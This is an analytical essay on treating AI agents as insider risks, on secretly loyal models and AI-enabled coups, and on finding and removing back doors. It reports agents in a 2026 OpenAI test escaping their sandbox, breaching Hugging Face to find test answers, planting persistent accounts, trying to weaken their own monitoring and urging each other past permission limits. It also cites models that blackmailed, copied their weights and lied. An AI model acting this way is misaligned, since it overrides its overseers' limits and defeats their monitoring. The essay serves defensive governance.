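An AI agent that writes code or runs experiments needs credentials, just as an engineer does, but it can use them much faster. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by agents between 9 and 13 July 2026, an average of more than two a minute. Checking each one for ten seconds would take a person about 49 hours.

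A company can also run thousands of copies of one model at once. If one run in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a company that starts 100 runs a day will see a failure about every three months, while one that starts 100,000 a day will see about ten every day. The copies have the same weights and tend to have the same faults, so one copy approving another's request is a much less independent check than approval by a human colleague.

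The evaluator Apollo Research argued in June 2026 that organisations should treat misaligned AI as an insider risk. Its memorandum, by Pistillo and colleagues, addresses the US government and its contractors, but most of the reasoning applies equally to AI companies.

The US government defines an insider risk as someone with authorised access who takes actions that could damage national security, "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition can therefore apply to an AI model whether or not the model has intentions in the human sense. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models meet both conditions. Models already operate on classified military networks, and in research settings they have sabotaged tasks, resorted to blackmail, tried to copy their own weights, gained access to restricted tools and lied about what they had done.

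Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from these models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. But most existing US policies define an insider as a person, so insider-risk programmes may not cover models, which could make AI the greater danger. They propose adversarial tests in conditions that resemble the model's actual job, continuous monitoring, and further controls that prevent harm when testing and monitoring fail.

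The argument about access is strong, but the evidence about behaviour was weaker in June. Most of it came from artificial tests, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models might behave differently in real use. Apollo also has an interest in the recommendations because it runs such tests. But there was a much more serious example within weeks.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. AI agents got out of the environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the test. According to Nguyen and colleagues, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages through an internal tool not meant for that use, and about 700 took part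 in the intrusion.

Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no sign of tampering with its public models, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The company detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

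OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the tests. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a security alert led staff to the same activity on 27 June, but that they decided the test could continue. After another alarm on 5 July, OpenAI repaired the affected tool and restarted the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling that alarm did not realise that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered.

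Most of the evidence about these early warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The agents mostly got in through accidental flaws and exposed credentials. But Nguyen and colleagues report that the agents also left unauthorised, persistent user accounts in OpenAI's internal tool. These accounts were back doors that no human had planned, so a search limited to suspicious employees would not have found them.

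California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. As IBTimes UK points out, this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

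### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The Hugging Face agents were insiders at OpenAI in Pistillo and colleagues' sense, but their behaviour does not fit the usual picture of a disloyal employee. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

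OpenAI's later analysis found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. Many agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly concluded that the marking scheme required more. A security team would not detect this danger by looking for debts or secret foreign contacts, and tasks that no model had solved were a better warning sign.

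Agents can also misjudge who has authority over them. OpenAI describes one that paused because its instructions did not seem to permit actions against Hugging Face. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline, and it resumed as if it had received proper permission. Some other agents refused to take part, so copies of a model do not always act alike. Still, a company should accept approvals only through a channel that agents cannot write to.

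| Control | For an employee | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | The company looks at one person's past | The company can test the model thousands of times, but the model may recognise a test |
| Deterrence | The person may fear prison or dismissal | Nobody has shown that any threat works reliably |
| Monitoring | Constant observation invades privacy | The company can read every action and the model's written reasoning |
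| Removal | Closing one person's accounts may be enough | The company must stop every copy and cancel every credential the copies obtained |

The table suggests that agents are easier than people to test and watch, but harder to deter and remove. OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, yet according to Nguyen and colleagues it was still finding an active copy on 29 July. "Functionally indistinguishable" is therefore too strong if it means that the same programme will work for people and agents, though it seems right about the damage that each can do.

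Many people think a human whistleblower sometimes deserves protection, but Pistillo and colleagues treat a model that secretly reports its employer as a possible source of leaks. A company can reasonably distinguish the two, because a model may have misunderstood what it saw, and thousands of copies could repeat the same mistake. But agents should still be able to alert a designated person inside the company, which may otherwise lose useful warnings.

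### Identities, permissions and owners

Each run of an agent should have its own identity, separate from the account of the person who started it. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the log may not show which of them acted, and cancelling the login stops both. If a thousand copies share an account, the company cannot cut off one without stopping the rest. The identity should record the model version, the task and a responsible employee, and it should expire when the task ends or that employee leaves.

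An agent's permissions have to be narrower than those of an employee in the same job. An engineer can judge when a technically possible action would be improper, but the July agents often failed to do so. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) calls an agent's freedom to choose how it pursues a task "delegated discretion". A company can reduce that discretion by, for example, giving an agent read-only access to a shared service and requiring human approval before it contacts any outside system.

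Gekker and colleagues asked more than twenty leaders and experts to rank priorities in AI security, and detailed permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from this kind of work. The July incident still supports the ranking, because agents that were supposed to work separately could pool their discoveries through a shared service.

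Permissions for internal tests need particular care. OpenAI deliberately left off some of the usual safeguards in testing to measure its models' full abilities. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. Removing safeguards from a model can be legitimate for this purpose, but the test then needs stronger barriers around it.

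Agents must also have no access to the systems that monitor them. Sabin reports that the July agents could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI later disclosed two incidents in which agents tried to weaken their own monitoring, according to t3n's *Sicherheitsvorfall bei OpenAI* (2026). Administrators should not be able to edit their own logs, and this rule applies at least as strongly to agents, which can try thousands of approaches.

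OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had already studied the incident.

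An escape during training on 20 September was a better test. OpenAI's system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But California's complaint alleges that the run continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. Both accounts may be true, since reviewers could have seen the alert without stopping the run. At the pace Hugging Face recorded in July, agents would take nearly 300 actions in two hours.

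OpenAI had said in August that it expected responders to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was false. It is not publicly known whether the September alert was that severe. If it was, and California is right, the rule failed within a month.

Every agent therefore needs an owner who can stop it immediately and is accountable for letting it run. Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the July agents "rogue" because the word draws attention away from the managers who set their goals and limits. They are right about who is responsible, and the missed warnings support them. But investigators still need to understand the agents' behaviour so that the company can decide what the next agents may safely do.

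A run's owner should not be the only person who decides whether to restart it, especially if they also have to meet a release date. OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. Those rules will separate the two duties only if an executive in a hurry cannot quietly overrule them.

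## What if managers or governments hold the hidden access?

Most staff controls assume that someone honest ranks above the insider. A second approver can refuse an engineer because the engineer cannot fire them, and the people who review separate logs can catch an administrator because they do not report to that administrator. But a chief executive may be able to fire the approver, rewrite the approval policy, end an investigation or order the security team to exempt an account. Each of these actions can look like ordinary management, so staff may go along with it without suspecting anything.

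The closest known example comes from Yahoo. Reuters reported in October 2016, citing former employees, that the company had secretly searched all its customers' incoming email in 2015 for information US intelligence officials wanted. According to the report, chief executive Marissa Mayer decided to obey a classified government demand, and email engineers wrote the search program without involving the security team. The security team discovered the program within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in. Its head, Alex Stamos, resigned and reportedly told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages. Yahoo called the article misleading.

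If Reuters was right, the program was a back door even though the chief executive had approved it, because the people responsible for access to the mail system did not know about it.

### The organisation's control and the leader's

An organisation's control of its systems can survive a change of leader. If the board replaces the chief executive, the successor takes on the powers of the job and the limits on them. But a former chief executive who had personal control would still have any private administrator password, and a model secretly loyal to that person would continue to serve their interests at the company's expense.

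A fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, follows a chief executive who gains this kind of control. He already has many administrator permissions and quietly collects more for a month. He then tells a few compliant employees that he is running a secret investigation into insider threats, and they give him the remaining access. Some of the monitoring is switched off, and copies of an AI model that keeps no logs and never refuses a request make the company's later models loyal to him. The government then puts a committee in charge and takes away his special access, but the models still serve him.

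The scenario assumes that he is hungry for power, that nobody can reliably check a model's goals, and that his company is well ahead of its rivals. The false investigation is probably its most useful detail, because security staff are likely to accept catching a spy as a reason for secrecy.

### How AI could help a few people seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the general argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies AI strategy. It has four main premises:

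1. AI that outperforms top human experts could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers whose cooperation a seizure of power has always needed.
2. Leaders of an AI company or a government could make this AI secretly loyal to themselves.
3. They could also reserve the strongest capabilities for themselves, so that nobody could oppose them with equally good AI.
4. Other people might not notice in time to stop them.

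If all four are true, a small group or even one person could take over a country, including an established democracy. The argument is about AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025. A head of state would not necessarily need secrecy and could openly insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, which avoids the technical problem of hiding a loyalty. Hidden access matters more to company leaders, who have no public claim to command an army.

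The historical part of the first premise is sound. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough because other troops stood aside. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025), Davidson estimated that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. But he expects armies to use hundreds of different AI systems, which contractors and less powerful AI models may review. He thinks it might be very hard for one company's model to give one person control of them all.

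Replacement has gone much further inside AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in November. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. This implies people review about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. The monitors check far more transcripts, but whoever manages them can change what they look for.

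Pistillo and colleagues also find that people still set the overall direction of research and that senior staff make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. They see this as a remaining safeguard against misaligned AI. It is much less reassuring if the danger is a disloyal executive, because executives are among the last people left in the process.

### Can a leader rely on a secretly loyal model?

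Forethought concedes that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025, because the work needed many people and the deception was easy to discover. It expects this to change when AI can do the work. A chief executive could then tell obedient AI systems to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive, and that model could pass the loyalty to its successor.

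Dave Banerjee considers the technical obstacles in more detail in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). One is that training might teach a model the wrong behaviour. Someone who wanted a model to favour North Korea's leader in a few conversations might end up with one that praised authoritarian governments generally, which people would notice. He finds little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, because the small models that researchers have trained to be loyal mostly behaved as intended.

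Later training is another problem for the attacker. If somebody plants a loyalty in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the remaining three months of ordinary training might remove it unless the model resists correction, perhaps by pretending to have changed. Planting the loyalty at the end would avoid those three months, but companies continue to train their models after release.

A leader would also have to trust that the model was loyal. The AI Futures Project points out that a model loyal to its chief executive would look the same from outside as one using him for its own ends. This uncertainty might deter a cautious leader, though probably not a reckless one.

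There is already a mild example of a model deferring to one person. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that a leading model in public use consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The abstract does not name the model, but in July 2025 users of xAI's Grok 4 saw it searching for Elon Musk's opinions. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with the company. The searches were visible to users, but if xAI's account is correct, the case suggests that a model can favour its owner without anyone planting a loyalty.

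### Keeping the best models for a few people

Forethought expects access to the best AI to become more concentrated, because training is increasingly expensive and companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. Executives could also demand unmonitored versions, saying that monitoring would slow their work or create legal risk.

Companies already withhold dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but a leader with exclusive access to one model would still face rivals with models of their own. The premise therefore depends heavily on one company getting far ahead of the others, which Banerjee forecasts is more likely than not.

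Good security can concentrate control further. If a company cuts the number of people who can use a model from 500 to 10 to prevent theft, fewer people could notice that one of the 10 is misusing it. Forethought suggests sharing dangerous capabilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors, employees and officials from different branches of government, without making them public. Each additional group adds some risk of theft.

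### Would anyone notice?

It is hard to keep a large conspiracy secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a secret loyalty has a 5% chance of reporting it. If 50 engineers know and decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is

0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.08, or 8%

If only three people know, the chance that the secret is kept is about 86%. The argument that it could be kept therefore depends on whether AI can reduce the number of people involved. Davidson told AXRP that a company could not just ask its whole staff to keep quiet about a coup, and that later investigators might find the AI's hidden loyalty through training records or stored weights. A test invented five years later could also expose it.

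People do not decide independently, though. Frightened or admiring employees may all stay silent, and employees who each see only one step may not realise there is anything to report. The engineers who wrote Yahoo's search program reportedly did not tell the company's security team, which discovered the program on its own.

Banerjee argues that defenders have five advantages against hidden access that they lack against misalignment, which can arise during training without anyone intending it. Some of these advantages are weaker when the suspect runs the company.

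| Advantage for the defenders | How a disloyal executive could weaken it |
|---|---|
| They can copy the attacker's method and learn what traces it leaves | Keep the best models and computers away from them |
| They can monitor what people ask AI researchers to do, since those requests are in ordinary language | Use a model that keeps no logs |
| They can have rival companies' models check each other, since the same person is unlikely to control them all | Stop outsiders' models from examining the company's own |
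| They can remove a culprit whom they have caught, and then train a clean model | Decide who investigates and who gets dismissed |
| They can test for loyalty to each plausible beneficiary | Forbid tests that use the executive's name |

Banerjee estimates about 25 high-priority possible beneficiaries of a hidden loyalty, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to the training systems. That is few enough to test for loyalty to each one, but Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly missed a planted loyalty even when they knew whom it served. Inspecting the training data is more promising, but an outside auditor needs the company's permission.

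Banerjee calls the first advantage a weak claim, because a method for planting loyalties may not provide a way to detect them. He claims only that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, and he is not confident that companies have the monitoring they need. The advantages he describes seem real against a rogue engineer or a foreign spy, but most of them would work against a chief executive only if somebody else had the authority to use them.

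Nobody has a good estimate of the overall risk. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a company's chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. These guesses do not confirm each other, because they concern different events and may not be independent. The group thanks Davidson, his two co-authors and Banerjee for their help with the scenario.

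### Rules that the chief executive cannot change alone

Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives, and the AI Futures Project would apply the rule of least privilege to the chief executive. This is practical because a chief executive almost never needs to open a weight file or change training code. One who did would go through the same identity check, approval and logging as anyone else.

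It is harder to stop an executive from changing the rules. A chief executive who is not allowed to read a model's weights, but can edit the list of people who are, can easily get access by adding their own name. Changes to that list, the monitoring or the approval software should need consent from people the executive does not manage, such as a committee of independent directors. A delay of a few days before a change takes effect would also give security staff time to object. Urgent repairs would need an exception, and somebody should review each one afterwards.

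Models without the usual refusals could do the work of many human accomplices, so Forethought suggests that people use them only through software that records every request, or only with several people's permission. It also suggests that companies could avoid making such models. That would not fully solve the problem, because technical staff often retrain models for research and could remove the refusals themselves.

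Independent security staff can help if they have more power than Stamos had at Yahoo. Their head should report to the board as well as to the chief executive, and only the board should be able to dismiss that person. But a board may be unable to use its formal authority over a chief executive. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to his return with a largely new board. Nobody has suggested that the dispute was about a back door, but it also supports Forethought's first premise, because the employees' influence depended on the company being unable to operate without them.

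Outside auditors do not depend on the executive for their jobs, though they may depend on the company for access. Forethought wants them to see the model's internals, training data, training code and the history of changes to that code. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* cites an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with access to the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not.

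Buyers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. Davidson suggests, for example, that one company's AI could control a military robot while another's could shut it down. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of having a secretly loyal model. If the risks are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.25%. But the risks are not independent if both suppliers used the same AI model to write their software, or if one government pressed both to obey it. A buyer who gives half the robots to each supplier gains less protection, because one secretly loyal model would still control half of them.

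Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power. But it argues that some, such as a contract with a government, can't be removed without the consent of others, and that removing the rest would take time and attract attention. It adds that many leaders might never plan a coup but would take an easy opportunity if they had one. This last point seems the most persuasive, since companies limit what ordinary employees can do for the same reason.

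### When the government would benefit

Government oversight can limit a company's leaders, but the government might also want a model that serves it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that the US executive branch has this conflict of interest. Its agencies test models for hidden loyalties and also decide which companies get chip export licences and government contracts. In 2025, for example, the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or a company's founder, but little reason to look for loyalty to a president.

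The think tank worries that officials may not need to ask for a hidden loyalty, because a company that depends on a regulator learns to anticipate what the regulator likes. It does not claim that any official has asked for one. It proposes an evaluator that would report to Congress and publish its results where possible, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which already audits federal agencies.

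This would probably help when different parties control Congress and the presidency, but the evaluator might be less willing to look when one party controls both. The think tank also wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models without waiting for Congress. They could at least compare how a model treats different politicians, though they might miss anything subtle without access to the training data.

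### The case for built-in government access

Some laws openly require companies to give governments access, and there are serious arguments for this. Police with a court order may be unable to read a kidnapper's or terrorist's messages because the service provider has no key. Similar arguments apply to AI. If a company loses control of a dangerous model, it may be slow to admit the problem, so a government might want its own way to stop the computers running it. The government might also want to know whether restricted chips have gone to another country.

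Abelson, Anderson and thirteen other computer scientists and security specialists gave the standard reply in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), written when US and British officials were asking for guaranteed access to encrypted data. They made three main objections.

Guaranteed access conflicts with good security practice. Many modern services create a temporary key for each conversation and then delete it, so someone who breaks in later cannot read old messages. A service that must be able to show those messages to the police has to keep the key or a copy of the messages. Access systems also add complexity, and each extra feature may interact with others in ways that create flaws. The keys become a very valuable target, because a criminal or foreign spy who stole them could read everything that the police can.

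Another question is which governments should have access. A company that builds a key for the United States would find it hard to refuse one to China or Russia if it operates there. If several governments held separate keys, an AI company would have to trust the staff and computers of several more organisations.

### What Salt Typhoon reached

The best evidence comes from telephone networks, which a 1994 US law requires phone companies to make ready for court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, might have had access for months to the systems that AT&T, Verizon and Lumen used to handle wiretap requests.

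The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed part of this in November. They said hackers linked to China had stolen many customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. China could use that information to learn which of its spies the United States was watching. By the end of the year, the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims.

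Salt Typhoon clearly supports the argument that access systems attract spies, but it is weaker evidence that such systems let spies in. In August 2025, US and allied agencies reported that the hackers had mainly exploited known flaws in routers and other network equipment, so they could probably have stolen call records even if nobody had built a wiretap system. An older case is closer to the warning in *Keys Under Doormats*. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly activated wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek telephone exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

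The danger of government access to an AI facility depends on what that access allows. A thief who stole a key to the model's weights could copy the model, and an intruder who gained permission to change the training code could build a hidden loyalty into it. A switch that can only stop the computers would expose no secrets, though an enemy could still use it to shut down the country's AI industry at a critical moment. If a government insists on access, the power to stop the computers is much safer than the power to read the weights or change the training code.

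### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American company Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

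Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post on 5 August that the chips also had no "kill switches" and should never have them. He argued that a hidden or permanent control would help hackers, and cited the failure of the Clipper chip. He distinguished such controls from optional software that the owner knows about and can turn off, such as a service for finding a lost phone.

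China's suspicion had some basis in American politics. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require restricted AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Congressman Bill Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence. But the bill did not show that Nvidia had already built such features, and China had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of American chips. The accusation is unproven on the published evidence. Nvidia's denial does not fully settle the matter, because outsiders cannot inspect every circuit and program in a modern chip.

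A location check can work without satellite navigation. A server sends a coded question to the chip, which signs its answer with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the answer takes *t* seconds to return, the chip's distance *d* from the server, in kilometres, can be at most

*d* = 200,000 × *t* ÷ 2

An answer within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai could not pass this test with a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could cheat by answering from another computer near the server.

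In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A check the customer knows about is not a back door, and one that only reports a location does not let anyone read the weights or stop a training run. Foster's proposal would go further by giving somebody outside the facility a say over whether its chips run. A public law could make that legitimate, but the facility would still lose some control.

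### Emergency access that people know about

Organisations also need ways around their own controls. Suppose the approval software fails at night while an intruder is copying files, and the engineers on duty cannot get permission to disconnect the storage. With documented emergency access, two of them could take sealed security keys from separate safes and use them together. The system would immediately alert the security team and an independent director, record every command in a log the engineers cannot edit, and end their access after an hour. Somebody else would review the event and replace the keys.

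A back door could give the same engineers the same powers, but the security team could not test or withdraw it without knowing it existed. If the chief executive keeps a third key that is not in the document, that key is a back door.

A government could have access to a facility without holding a permanent key that could be stolen. Officials would bring a lawful order to the company, and its staff would carry it out under the usual approvals. This would fail if the company refused or if its leaders were the problem. The government could then order the electricity supplier to disconnect the building, but someone would also have to shut down its batteries and generators.

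A government may have good reason to keep an investigation secret from the public and most employees, but a secrecy order that also keeps it from the security chief can turn lawful access into a back door. The security chief should be cleared to know about every exception to the normal access rules, so that the team can tell the government's program from a hacker's.

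## How is a back door found and removed?

A security team that knows every approved way into its systems can search for back doors by looking for anything it hasn't approved. An account without an owner, a program that differs from the approved copy, or a connection that nobody can explain might be one. Most will turn out to be harmless, such as an update that somebody forgot to record, and a skilled intruder will try to make a back door look equally harmless.

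### Where to look

Accounts and keys are the easiest place to start. The team lists every account and login key that the machines accept, then looks for each one in the staff directory and the register of exceptions. CISA's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint guide by the cybersecurity agencies of five countries, recommends looking for extra login keys on people's accounts and for accounts that seem to belong to a background program but let a person type commands. These checks should find a forgotten test account, but not a password written into a program, which isn't on any list of accounts.

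The team can find altered programs by comparing the hash of the software on each machine with the hash of the approved version. It should do this from outside the machine, because an intruder who controls a machine can make it report the approved hash. A match also doesn't show that the software is safe if a compromised compiler built the approved version.

Network traffic can reveal a back door even when nobody has recognised its code, because the intruder has to communicate with it. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) recommends that organisations keep a map of their authorised connections, which makes unauthorised ones easier to see. A program that contacts an outside server every five minutes is fairly easy to spot because it makes 288 evenly spaced connections a day, but someone who connects twice a month during office hours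 is much harder to notice.

Decoy credentials are passwords or keys that no job requires. The team leaves them where an intruder would look, and any attempt to use one sets off an alarm. If an intruder finds 20 passwords, two of them decoys, and tries five at random, the chance of avoiding both decoys is

(15 ÷ 20) × (14 ÷ 19) ≈ 0.55, or 55%

The alarm therefore catches this intruder 45% of the time, or 76% of the time if the intruder tries ten passwords. Honest staff have almost no reason to touch a decoy, so false alarms should be much rarer than with software that looks for unusual behaviour. But decoys will not catch an insider who helped place them, or someone whose back door needs no password.

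Outside testers can check whether the other methods work. In one exercise, CISA's testers met their first objectives and then switched to a wider and often cruder range of tools to see what the defenders would notice. They left the logs intact so that the defenders could trace the whole break-in, and afterwards proposed better ways to detect it. A company could also ask testers to plant a harmless hidden account and time how long its staff take to find it. Testers might still miss a route that an earlier intruder has hidden.

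People sometimes find a back door when they aren't looking for one. Andres Freund found the one in XZ Utils because his logins were half a second slow. CISA recommends teaching staff whom to contact about a suspected incident and what to leave alone, because some people will try to fix the problem themselves and make it worse. A company that wants reports from its staff has to accept a lot of false alarms without complaining.

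### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Investigators believe the group spies for China. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The most detailed public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel with members from government and industry.

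When someone signs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that it signs with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and lets the person in. The group Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys, which worked much like a back door because it let the group make tokens for other people's accounts and skip the sign-in completely.

The key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, still worked even though Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped replacing them after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff about old keys that were still active. An accidental flaw in the software that checked tokens also let the consumer key open business and government accounts. Together, the key and the flaw gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange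 Online account.

The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid for a premium licence that included a log of every access to its mailboxes, and its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access. On 16 June the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. CISA later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in this log.

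Customers without the premium licence had no detailed log of earlier activity to check. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim and switched on the detailed log, which only recorded activity from then on. Microsoft first reported that the intruders had entered Commerce's accounts on 21 June, but its own records later showed that they had been there since 6 June. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies include basic security logs at no extra charge, which seems right, since only one victim had both the log and a rule that caught the intruders.

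Microsoft initially assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or taken over devices. On Microsoft's early advice, British investigators spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as possible, which turned out to be pointless. Microsoft discovered the forged tokens on about 26 June. (The Board also says that Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, so one of the dates is probably wrong.) After Microsoft cancelled the key, no legitimate system was using it, so any new attempt to sign with it had to come from the intruders, which helped Microsoft work out whose accounts they had reached.

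Microsoft could not establish how or when Storm-0558 got the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation: the key had ended up in a crash dump, a file that a system saves when it fails, and Storm-0558 had found it there through an engineer's account that the group compromised in 2021. But Microsoft had found no crash dump that contained the key. It told the Board this in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024.

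It was also unclear whether the group had taken other keys. Microsoft's logs normally went back only 30 days, so the intrusion might have begun before 15 May, the date the company had published. The Board considered an unexplained loss of a key far more serious than an explained one, because the company cannot know whether it has closed the route the intruders used.

### Why the team should close every route together

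An intruder who has been inside for weeks has probably set up several ways back in. If the security team resets one stolen password, the intruder learns that somebody has noticed and can switch to another login, create new accounts or destroy evidence. CISA gives a similar warning about blocking the intruder's internet address. The intruder can easily switch to a new address, and the team can no longer watch the old one.

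If an intruder has four ways in and the team has an independent 80% chance of finding each, its chance of finding all four is only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%. The team should therefore search quietly for as long as it safely can, then close all the known ways in at the same time.

Waiting is also risky, because the intruder still has access. If someone is copying model weights over a fast connection, the team should cut the connection immediately, even if this warns the thief. If the intruder seems only to be reading old documents, it may be worth watching for a few more days.

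### The order of recovery

The team first contains the damage. It can often do this discreetly, for example by reducing an account's privileges instead of closing it, or by lowering the limit on outgoing data. The people involved should not discuss their plans on the company's chat system, because the intruder may be reading it.

Next, investigators preserve evidence before anyone restarts or cleans a machine. A computer's memory may hold the only copy of the intruder's program, and that copy is lost when the power goes off. CISA's 2020 guide puts this step before containment, which is the better order when the danger is not urgent. The US government obtained a copy of the disk from a server that the group Storm-0558 had rented, and the copy revealed another compromised State Department account.

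The team then replaces credentials, including the keys that create other credentials. In many Windows networks, one account signs everyone's access tickets. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* tells administrators to reset this account's password twice, because the system also remembers the previous one. Administrators do this early but leave most other passwords until the machines have been rebuilt. This makes sense because an intruder could capture a new password typed into a compromised machine. An AI company also has to replace its agents' credentials and the keys it uses to sign model files.

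After that, the team rebuilds the machines from trusted copies. CISA recommends rebuilding any computer that the intruder altered, but a computer may not need rebuilding if the intruder only read data on it. For network equipment, CISA recommends checking the hashes and, where possible, reinstalling known good software. The team has to deal with the management controllers inside the servers separately.

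CISA wrote its guidance for office networks, so an AI company also has to check its models and data. It should do this before reconnecting the training cluster, since a clean cluster could otherwise go on training a compromised model.

Finally, the company restores access in stages, starting with a few closely watched machines. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warns executives that removing a skilled intruder will mean several days without an internet connection. A week without signs of the intruder after reconnecting is only weak evidence that the intruder is gone. If an intruder who still had access had a 10% chance of being noticed each day, the company would have a 48% chance of seeing nothing in a week and a 4% chance in 30 days.

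### Three models made during an intrusion

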